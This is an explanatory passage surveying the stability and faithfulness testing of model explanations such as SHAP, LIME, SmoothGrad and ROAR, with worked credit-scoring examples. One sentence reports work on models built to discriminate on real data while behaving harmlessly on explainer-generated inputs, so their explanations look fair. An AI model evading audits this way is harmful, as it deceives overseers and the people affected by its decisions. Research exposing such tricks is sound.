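When two features are correlated, a model can produce the same score with different weights. Suppose the bank's records contain two identical debt columns. A model could put the full weight of −3 on either column, or −1.5 on each, and every applicant would get the same score. With the even split, the refused applicant's contributions are −1.5 for each debt column and −2 for income. Income replaces debt as the top feature, although the lending policy has not changed.

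Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking method can fully avoid this problem when features are correlated. Training can then produce one good model that relies more on feature A and another that relies more on feature B. A faithful ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it can change when the developer retrains. A ranking that never changes must either misdescribe one of the models or declare a tie. Caraker et al. checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant.

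Their example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. If the model is retrained 20 times, SHAP can rank income first in about half of the runs. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings describe a feature's importance across a whole dataset, so the 68% figure does not measure how often the main reason for one person's refusal would change.

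The size of the problem depends on the type of model:

- **Gradient boosting** builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The feature that the first tree picks absorbs most of the shared information. In an idealised case with correlation ρ, it ends up with 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the importance of its partner, or about 2.8 times for a correlation of 0.8.
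- **Lasso**, a form of linear regression that sets unneeded weights to zero, can drop one of the two features altogether.
- **Random forests** build their trees independently, so the arbitrary choices tend to average out.

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their SHAP values. If the gap between two features' importances has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across trainings, they advise using at least 2.71 × σ² / Δ² models. A gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 requires 25 models, and half that gap requires 98. Truly interchangeable features receive equal importance in the average. But the average describes a family of models, and the bank used only one of them to refuse the applicant.

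### Retraining

Retraining can change explanations even without strong correlations. Neural networks usually start from random weights and process the training examples in random order. Many also use dropout, which switches off random units during training. Retraining therefore produces many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the effects of random starting weights, example order and dropout. Varying the starting weights often gave a wider spread of accuracy than varying either of the others, and so fewer near-best models. Models with indistinguishable test accuracy were still not interchangeable, and the number of near-best models was a poor guide to how much they disagreed about individual cases.

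Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed after retraining the model and after resampling the background data. Retraining generally changed them more on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, while resampling changed them more on two with about 45,000. They suggest that a wider range of models can fit a small dataset. A developer with little data may therefore gain more from stabilising the model than from giving the explainer more samples.

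Two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions for the same person. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) used two models to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. The models differed only in how they measured the distance between scans. They scored 0.825 and 0.826 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they ranked the most influential brain regions quite differently. However, across the study, models with similar overall performance also gave some people different scores or labels, so part of the change in explanations may reflect a change in predictions. A stricter comparison would include only people for whom both models give nearly the same score.

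### Is the explainer or the model at fault?

If the bank retrains its model and the applicant's explanation changes, both explanations may be correct, each for the model it describes. Two similar applicants may also have different but correct explanations if a single model treats them very differently. Making their explanations more alike would hide that difference in treatment.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved that smooth models lead to stable explanations. They consider pairs of inputs from the data that lie within a distance r of each other. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if, for at least a share 1 − α of these pairs, the score changes by no more than L times the distance between the inputs. The definition allows some exceptions, so it can be used for neural networks,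 which are rarely smooth everywhere.

The theorem guarantees that, for at least a share 1 − β of the pairs, SHAP attributions differ by at most 2 × √d × L times the distance between the two inputs, where d is the number of features. The share of exceptions β can be larger than α because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with some features hidden, and the model may be less smooth on those inputs.

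The proof uses the fact that a SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between the score with a feature and the score without it. Moving to a nearby input changes each of those two scores by at most L times the distance, so the attribution changes by at most twice that. Combining d attributions into one straight-line distance multiplies the limit by √d. For the bank's formula, L is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, and d is 2, so the limit is about 10.2. The actual ratio is 3, well below the limit.

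Khan and colleagues trained versions of a four-layer network with a strong limit on L, a weak limit or no limit. Limiting L made explanations more stable for SHAP, RISE and CXPlain, which all work by hiding features.

The guarantee does not cover every explainer. LIME usually sorts the values in a table into bins before it fits its weights. This binning can give two applicants on either side of a bin's edge very different explanations, however smooth the model is.

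Gradients are a harder case because the ripple in the bank's formula can reverse the sign of income's gradient, even though it changes income's SHAP value by at most 0.02. The rippled formula is still fairly smooth by Khan and colleagues' definition, with L at about 5.8. Both explanations describe the model accurately, but SHAP compares the applicant with reference inputs, while the gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in income, so the gradient is the wrong measure for someone deciding whether to earn more.

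### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad's averaging evens out such ripples. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, SmoothGrad gives a slope for income in the rippled formula between 1.97 and 2.03 for every applicant, close to the 2 in the original formula.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) showed that C-LIME, a version of LIME, has the same effect. C-LIME handles continuous features without bins and weights every noisy copy of the input equally. With enough copies, it returns the same explanation as SmoothGrad. Each feature's attribution is the covariance between that feature and the score across the copies, divided by the variance of the noise.

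They also state a limit on how fast this explanation can change. If G is the largest gradient of the model and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the Lipschitz constant of the explanation is at most G / (2σ), so doubling σ halves the limit.

This bound is too low by a factor of 2 because the proof leaves out a 2 in the difference between two probability distributions. A score of 3 × |x| is a counterexample. Its gradient is −3 to the left of zero and 3 to the right. With σ = 0.1, the stated limit is 15, but the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of about 24 at zero. Correcting the proof gives G / σ, or 30 in this example. More noise still gives a steadier explanation.

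The guarantee assumes a very large number of copies. With only a few, random sampling makes the explanation unstable again. In tests on Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping, SmoothGrad became steady after about 200 copies and was more stable than C-LIME. On the bankruptcy data, it needed fewer copies when there was less noise, even though the theoretical limit is weaker when σ is small. More noise also averages over a wider region around the input, which can reduce fidelity.

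### Models trained to give stable explanations

A developer can also change the model itself. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced networks that produce an explanation as part of each prediction. For each input, the network computes a weight for every feature, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The features can be the raw inputs or a few learned concepts, such as diagonal strokes in a handwritten digit.

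Weights that can change freely from one input to the next may explain nothing. The bank's score, 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1, stays the same if income has the weight 2 − 3 × debt / income and debt has the weight 0. For the applicant with income 3 and debt 2, both weights are then 0, even though both features affect the score. To discourage this, self-explaining networks are trained with a penalty on the distance between the weights and the actual slopes of the score. Here the weights are (0, 0) and the slopes are (2, −3), so the penalty is about 3.6.

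The penalty reduced accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting, and it improved accuracy on some other data. The self-explaining networks were also far more stable than LIME, SHAP and the other methods in a worst-case test. If anything, the test was harder on the networks, because it could use gradients to search for their worst cases but used only a limited search without gradients for the other methods.

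Mehrpanah and colleagues compared newer ways to train a flatter model. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on a small set of photographs, using the sensitivity measure described above:

| Training method | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Training on inputs altered to cause errors | 78% | 0.21 |
| Training to withstand small changes in the weights | 79% | 0.30 |
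| Softplus instead of ReLU from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The network with the most stable explanations was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing among ten classes. The gradient penalty worked well but made training about four times slower. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, worked about as well without slowing training. Large steps tend to move training away from solutions where a small change in the weights causes a large change in error. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, this lower sensitivity to changes in the weights also means lower sensitivity to changes in the input.

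The higher learning rate often fails to stabilise explanations based on attention weights, which show how strongly a transformer draws on each part of its input. The higher rate tends to concentrate attention on fewer parts, and concentrated attention can shift further when the input changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch on small datasets, so their results don't show whether the method works for large pretrained models.

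## How is fidelity tested by changing the input?

An explanation of a model's output implies something about how that output would change if the input were different. To test fidelity, researchers change the input, run the model again and compare the result with what the explanation implied, as in the first section's example of the refused applicant's debt.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sort the common tests by what an explanation implies. Some tests check whether an attribution predicts how much the score changes when the input changes. Others check whether the model depends on the features an explanation names, or whether those features alone are enough to produce the output.

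In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for the input x. For a classifier, this is the score of the class that the model predicted for the original input, even when it predicts a different class for an altered input.

### What it means to remove a feature

Most of the tests remove features, so the tester has to choose what to put in their place. Sarpong and Commey describe three options, which for the applicant's debt would be:

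- **A single reference value**, such as the approved applicant's debt of 1.
- **An average over many reference values.** The tester runs the model with the debts of many other people and averages the scores.
- **An average over likely values.** The tester uses only debts that are typical of people with the applicant's income.

The third option avoids unlikely combinations of features, but it requires an estimate of how the features vary together. The two averages are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

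The tester can delete words from a text. For images, common replacements for pixels are black, the average colour and a blurred copy of the picture. A photograph with blocks of pixels blacked out is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange and not because the missing pixels mattered.

### Attributions should predict score changes

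**Surrogate R-squared** applies to methods such as LIME that fit a surrogate model near the input. The tester draws new inputs x′ from the same neighbourhood and compares the surrogate's output g(x′) with the model's:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x′) − g(x′))² / Σ(f(x′) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the model's average score over those inputs. R² is higher when the surrogate's outputs are closer to the model's near the input. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that always returns the average. If the model's scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the surrogate's are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, R² is 1 − 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.75.

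Khadka and colleagues tested 18 combinations of dataset and model. LIME's R² averaged 0.502 across them, and was only 0.026 for the simple neural network on the forest-cover data. The best version of their own method, ABLE, averaged 0.906. ABLE finds pairs of points just on either side of the boundary where the model's decision flips, and fits its surrogate to those pairs.

The comparison was slightly uneven because Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on points from that method's own sampling procedure. R² also depends on how much the model's score varies in the neighbourhood. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.91, a surrogate that is off by only 0.005 each time can have an R² of 0.

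**Infidelity** tests the numbers in the attribution directly. Yeh and colleagues define it as the average, over many changes I, of

(I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The change I has one number for each feature, and φ is the attribution per unit of each feature. Multiplying each feature's change by its attribution and adding the products gives the predicted difference in score. Lower infidelity is better because it means the attributions predict the size of each difference more accurately.

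For the bank's formula, the attribution per unit is 2 for income and −3 for debt. The rival attribution from the first section, which blamed the whole gap of −5 on income, amounts to 5 for income and 0 for debt. Replacing the applicant's values with those of the approved applicant gives:

| Values replaced | Actual difference in score | Correct attribution predicts | Rival attribution predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
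| Income | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| Debt | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Both | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The rival's infidelity is 9 if the tester replaces one feature at a time, but 0, the same as for the correct attribution, if the tester always replaces both features together. Whether infidelity reveals an error therefore depends on which changes the tester makes.

Yeh and colleagues proved that several existing methods minimise infidelity for particular changes to the input. The plain gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and SHAP for removing groups of features with a certain weighting. The choice of changes can therefore determine which method scores best. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing whole squares, since removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

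**Faithfulness correlation** comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. The tester picks many sets S of features, all of the same size, and replaces each set with reference values. The measure is the correlation, across those sets, between

Σ φᵢ over the features in S, and f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

In this formula, φᵢ is the feature's whole contribution, not its contribution per unit. The measure is high when the sums of the attributions rise and fall with the differences in score. Because it is a correlation, multiplying every attribution by ten leaves it unchanged but would make infidelity much worse.

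Even 20 features form 15,504 sets of five, so Bhatt and colleagues test a random sample of the sets and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

### Disturbing the named features should move the score

**Comprehensiveness** is a test for rationales. DeYoung and colleagues delete the rationale R from a text and record the fall in the score:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the model's original prediction falls when the rationale, the part of the input identified as the reason for that prediction, is removed. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6. Higher values are better because they indicate that the prediction depends more on the rationale. A negative value means that the probability rose when the rationale was removed.

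To test an attribution in the same way, DeYoung and colleagues turn it into a rationale by taking the words with the highest values, as many as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. Because this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they also average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They score a random ranking for comparison.

On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and the random ranking 0.058. On one dataset of clinical trial reports, the model's attention weights agreed with the passages people had marked far better than a random ranking did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). The highlighted words were plausible, but deleting them made almost no difference to the model (their comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for the random ranking).

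**Deletion curves** show what happens as features disappear in order of importance. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes a version for images that destroys one region after another. Its summary score is the average fall after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to L regions:

1 / (L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x after k removals)], for k from 0 to L

The score is higher when a ranking puts the most influential regions first. The 2015 paper also reverses the order, starting with the least relevant region, and measures the area between the two curves. A good ranking gives a large area, but a better classifier or a cleaner way of destroying regions can also increase it. The area is therefore a fair comparison of explanations only if the classifier and the method of destroying regions stay fixed.

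*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses the area under the curve of the remaining probability as parts of the image are removed, so lower values are better. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full image, and removing three equal parts in order of importance lowers it to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0. The area is about 0.28. If another order gives 0.85, 0.7 and 0, the area is about 0.67.

**Perturbation of important features** adds noise to features instead of removing them. In *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for tabular data, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) call the result the prediction gap on important features, or PGI:

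PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ has noise on the k most important features

They repeat this for different values of k and take the area under the resulting curve. PGI is higher when varying an explanation's top features moves the prediction more. The vertical bars mean that a rise in the score counts as much as a fall, unlike in comprehensiveness. In the bank's formula, shifting debt by 0.5 in either direction moves the score by 1.5, while shifting income by 0.5 moves it by 1, so with k = 1, an explanation that ranks debt first gets a higher PGI than one that ranks income first.

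### The named features should be enough

**Sufficiency** is the counterpart of comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues keep the rationale and delete everything else:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when it is given only the rationale, so lower values are better despite the name. On the film reviews, LIME scored 0.093 and the random ranking 0.330. A negative value means the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text.

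**Insertion curves** reverse the deletion process. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restore the pixels in order of importance and measure the area under the resulting probability curve. A larger area is better, because the probability rises early when the first few pixels are enough to recover the prediction.

The insertion test starts from a blurred image because a plain background can create false evidence. If the first restored pixels form an oval on a grey canvas, for example, the classifier may label it a balloon. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

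RISE itself hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives more weight to pixels that were visible when the score was high. These are its results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, alongside three other methods. Grad-CAM, the only one that needs access to the network's internals, combines late-layer activations with gradients, and the sliding window is a form of occlusion:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
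|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The four methods rank in the same order on both tests, but the two orders can differ. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. In deletion, the image stays close to the original for the first few steps, so removing a few well-chosen pixels can sharply lower the model's score. Insertion starts far from the original, and a spread-out map restores more of the useful secondary detail. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its early steps test the model near the input being explained.

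**Perturbation of unimportant features**, or PGU, uses the same formula as PGI but adds the noise to the features outside the top k. Lower values are better because they mean the features left out have little effect on the prediction. For the bank's formula with k = 1 and shifts of 0.5, ranking debt first gives a gap of 1, because income is shifted, while ranking income first gives 1.5.

### A case where sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree

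Suppose a model's score is 0.6 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 is present. All three are present, so the score is 0.9. Here are four possible rationales:

| Rationale | Score with these features only | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {3} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
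| {1, 3} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {1, 2} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The rationale {1} is better than {3} by sufficiency but worse by comprehensiveness, because feature 2 can stand in for feature 1, so removing feature 1 alone changes nothing. The two measures also rank two-feature rationales differently. The rationale {1, 3} has perfect sufficiency, but {1, 2} has twice its comprehensiveness.

Tests of attributions run into the same difficulty. SHAP gives each of the three features 0.3. Another attribution, (0, 0, 0.3), assigns each feature the amount the score falls when only that feature is removed. SHAP's infidelity is 0.06 whether the tester removes one feature at a time or two. The alternative's infidelity rises from 0 with one feature removed to 0.12 with two, because it wrongly implies that removing both feature 1 and feature 2 would not lower the score.

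Faithfulness correlation varies even more. The alternative scores a perfect 1 for single features and −1, the worst possible value, for pairs. SHAP's score is undefined because its attributions add up to the same total for every set of a given size.

Shanklin and colleagues proved a similar result with four features and a model whose score never falls when a feature is added. They constructed three attributions for one output, and infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one first.

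### Removing features and retraining the model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to separate the loss of information from the strangeness of an altered image. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
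3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Under ROAR, a ranking scores better the further accuracy falls when a new network is trained without the top-ranked pixels. Accuracy falls further when those pixels carry information that the network cannot recover from the remaining ones.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Retraining on such images raised accuracy to 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. A deletion test without retraining would have wrongly credited the random ranking with removing that information.

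Another test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. It removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

The main experiment tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image datasets, with five networks trained for each altered dataset. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals) all did worse than a random ranking. They were also no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. SmoothGrad, which makes explanations more stable, did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better, one that squares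 the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that uses their variance.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. In the three-feature example, a model retrained without feature 1 could rely on feature 2 and lose no accuracy, even if the original model relied only on feature 1. To detect duplicated information, they measure accuracy at several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop once every copy is gone.

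They also tried the reverse, keeping only the top-ranked pixels and retraining. This distinguished the methods much less clearly, since many different selections of pixels are enough to recognise an image. Researchers have used ROAR widely since, although *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that it consistently favours blurry attributions.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also use a model whose important features they already know, and check whether the explanation finds them. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on logistic regressions and decision trees that were simple enough to read. The models were trained on book and DVD reviews, and each used at most ten features for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features the models used. A rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing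 a single word often has no effect on the prediction.

Larger models are harder to read, so researchers often control the data instead. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The background doesn't help identify the shape, so the paper counts any importance given to the background as an error. It treats the whole shape as the correct explanation, which is reasonable but not certain, since a network might recognise a square from one corner.

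*AGOP-IxG* (2026) does something similar with tables of 20 features. In its simplest dataset, a weighted sum of five features determines the class and the other 15 are noise. The paper calculates the correct attribution in the same way as for the bank's formula, with the average as the reference input. It ignores signs and gives each contribution as a share of the total.

These answers describe how the researchers generated the data, and a trained model may work differently. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which the labels depend only on features A and B. If A is correlated with C and B with D, a model can be accurate while using only C and D. An explanation that correctly names C and D would then count as wrong. *AGOP-IxG* evaluates only examples that the network classifies correctly. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network can classify an example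 correctly using features that didn't determine its label.

The *OpenXAI* data generator avoids such shortcuts by making all features independent. It creates well-separated clusters of examples and randomly decides, for each cluster, which features affect the label and how strongly. Agarwal and colleagues proved that an accurate model trained on this data must follow the planted explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) requires researchers to build the model by hand as well, since training can produce many equally good models. It pairs these handmade models with matching synthetic data. The correct explanation is then certain, but nobody would use such a model in practice.

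Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep the trained model and take the correct answer from its behaviour. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. Removing the wings gives a clean picture of a wingless bird, with no black patch where the wings were. The true importance of a part is the fall in the score when it disappears:

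importance of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used methods. Their reference answer is true of the model even if the model has learned something undesirable, but it depends on removing one part at a time. In the three-feature example, the formula gives features 1 and 2 an importance of 0, so SHAP's value of 0.3 for each would count as an error, even though the model's score falls by 0.6 when both are missing.

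## Why do fidelity tests disagree, and which can be trusted?

Two fidelity tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Tomsett and colleagues found this in 2020 using reliability checks from psychometrics, the study of how well psychological tests measure what they are meant to. Sarpong and Commey report that popular tests correlated only weakly, and that the method one test ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another. Some results also depended heavily on settings that the tests' inventors had not documented.

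Fidelity tests may disagree because of measurement error, where flaws in the procedure distort measurements of the same thing. They may also disagree because they measure different things, in which case no improvement in procedure would make them agree. There is good evidence for both causes. A fidelity score is therefore evidence only for the particular claim that the test checks, and only if the test passes some basic controls.

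### Altered inputs can confuse the model

Most fidelity tests remove features, and the model's score can fall just because the altered input is unlike the data it was trained on. Training does not determine how a model should respond to such an input. The problem affects tabular data as well as photographs, since replacing one value at a time can create a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment.

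A dishonest developer can exploit this gap. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but follow a harmless rule on the unnatural inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The resulting explanations make the discriminatory decisions look fair.

Hooker and colleagues retrained the model on altered inputs so that the test inputs would resemble its training data. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and the model tested is no longer the one being explained. Another remedy is to fill the gaps with content from a generative model, though someone then has to check that the content is realistic.

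### The reference input can decide which method wins

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods with the deletion test, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They varied what replaced the deleted pixels: random noise, a single colour, shuffled or averaged neighbouring pixels, or a version of the picture that kept only some of its frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could pick one that favours a particular method.

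The same thing happens in a model with two pixels. Suppose the score is 2a + 3b, with a = 4 and b = 1. Replacing a with 0 lowers the score by 8, and replacing b with 0 lowers it by 3, so the deletion test favours ranking a first. If the test instead darkens each pixel by 0.5, the score falls by 1 for a and by 1.5 for b, so the test favours ranking b first. Integrated gradients with a black reference input ranks a first because it multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, while the plain gradient ranks b first because it uses only the weights.

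Picard and colleagues proved that integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input all get the best possible deletion score on any linear model when zeros replace the pixels. They also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, but that part of the proof has a sign error. Such noise raises pixel values on average, so ranking by weight gives the worst deletion score, and it would be best only if the test subtracted the noise. Their main point still holds, because the ideal ranking depends on the weights alone when the test adds noise, and on weight times pixel value when it uses zeros.

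Insertion rankings looked much steadier, changing little across 11 replacements on the ResNet-50. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each intermediate picture was by comparing the network's internal values for it with those for the most similar training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution pictures, while most of the deletion score came from pictures close to the training data. Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of replacement pixels, so it favours methods whose first few pixels produce something the network can recognise. The steadiness of its rankings is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

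Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but the combined rankings still varied when Picard and colleagues tried it with 10 replacements and 12 methods.

A good replacement would remove all the relevant information and still leave a picture that looks ordinary to the network. No existing replacement did both well. Realistic filling-in can fail badly. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it. When the test deletes the snow, the generative model may fill the gap with more snow, so the evidence is still in the picture.

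Picard and colleagues instead compute a separate reference image for each network. They adjust the image until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the image gives the network no evidence for any class. Using this image removed information more effectively than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. That makes it a better compromise, but doesn't show that the resulting rankings are correct.

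### Some explanations win by keeping more words

Attempts to avoid strange inputs can introduce new errors. Zhao and Shan designed two "soft" tests for language models, which select words at random instead of deleting or keeping a fixed set. The soft sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and blanks out the rest inside the model. It then measures how little the model's next-word probabilities change. The soft comprehensiveness test instead blanks out each word with a probability equal to its attribution.

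Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that an explanation with larger numbers keeps more words and so has an unfair advantage. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and came second of eight on soft sufficiency, scoring 0.132. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, kept 62 words and came first, with 0.138. Value Zeroing kept only 8 words and came last, with 0.032.

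Huang and Chan's correction raises every attribution to a power, chosen so that the test keeps the same expected share of the words for each method. For example, with attributions of (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), the test keeps 1.8 words on average. Their squares, (0.81, 0.36, 0.09), rank the words identically, but the test then keeps only 1.26. After the correction, the two explanations have identical numbers and get the same score. Huang and Chan repeat the test with target shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

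With this control, random attributions had the worst average soft sufficiency on both language models, Llama and Mistral. On soft comprehensiveness, random attributions still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. The real methods mostly beat random attributions only at target shares above 50%. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the explanations rank the wrong words highest.

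On one of the two models, the method with the best average comprehensiveness score depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Grad-ELLM has the best average across the five datasets, but it drops to fourth if BoolQ is left out. The test divides the change in the model's output from blanking out part of the text by the change from blanking out all of it. Every method scored between 1.56 and 2.40 on BoolQ, and a score above 1 means that blanking out part of the text changed the output more than blanking out all of it. This suggests that the partly blanked inputs were still strange to the model.

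### Randomising the model as a sanity check

An older check requires no reference input. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and recomputing the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels and tested whether its explanations differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

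Guided backpropagation and a related method, deconvolution, failed the random-weights check. Their maps can look convincing because they highlight the edges of objects, but those edges are in the picture whatever the network has learned.

Sarpong and Commey treat these checks as a minimum requirement. A method that produced new random numbers each time would pass both, because its output would always change.

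In a 2022 study that Shanklin and colleagues cite, Chan and colleagues compared fidelity tests by how often each one rated a faithful explanation above a random one. Including random explanations is worthwhile because the soft sufficiency test ranked random attributions second of eight.

### Training an explainer on the test itself

If insertion and deletion scores measure fidelity, the obvious way to get a faithful explanation is to optimise those scores directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, did this with a method called Ra-NEM. It adds a second network that produces a heat map for each image and leaves the original classifier unchanged. Each training step has three parts:

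1. Choose a random number k and keep the k pixels that the map ranks highest.
2. Replace the other pixels with black, a blurred copy of the image or random noise.
3. Adjust the second network so that the classifier gives its original prediction a higher probability.

One study compared nine methods on four image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.294 for plain gradients. Ra-NEM also passed a random-weights check, with a correlation of only 0.051 between its maps before and after randomisation.

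Its lead is hard to interpret because the test uses the same kinds of replacement as the training. If a map can score well because of a quirk in how the classifier reacts to half-black pictures, training will tend to produce such maps. A map can also score well even if the classifier reaches its answer by a different internal route. Møller and colleagues also report that Ra-NEM needs to black out less of the image to change the predicted class, but this test depends on black pixels too.

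Training on the score doesn't guarantee the best score, either. On an older network, VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth, scoring 0.139 below RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts its map in one step, without trying changes to the image being explained, and so sometimes highlights the wrong area.

They also tested how the choice of replacement affected scores on one classifier. Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black pixels, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur. RISE came second and integrated gradients third in all three cases. This stable ranking is more reassuring than Picard and colleagues' results, but the test covered only three methods, and Ra-NEM's lead was large enough to keep it first despite large changes in the scores.

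### Two very different masks with the same score

*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the tests do not detect an obvious difference between two heat maps. The input is a handwritten digit on a noisy background. One heat map marks about 25% of the image as important and the other marks about 89%. The classifier recognises the digit from either set of marked pixels. Both maps get a deletion score of 0.118. Their insertion scores are also identical, at 0.889, when the test removes or adds a fixed percentage of pixels at a time.

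These tests use the order of the pixels, so they can miss how much importance a map gives each one. The attributions (0.9, 0.6, 0.55) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.05) produce the same order and the same curve, but a viewer would read them differently because only the first makes all three pixels look important.

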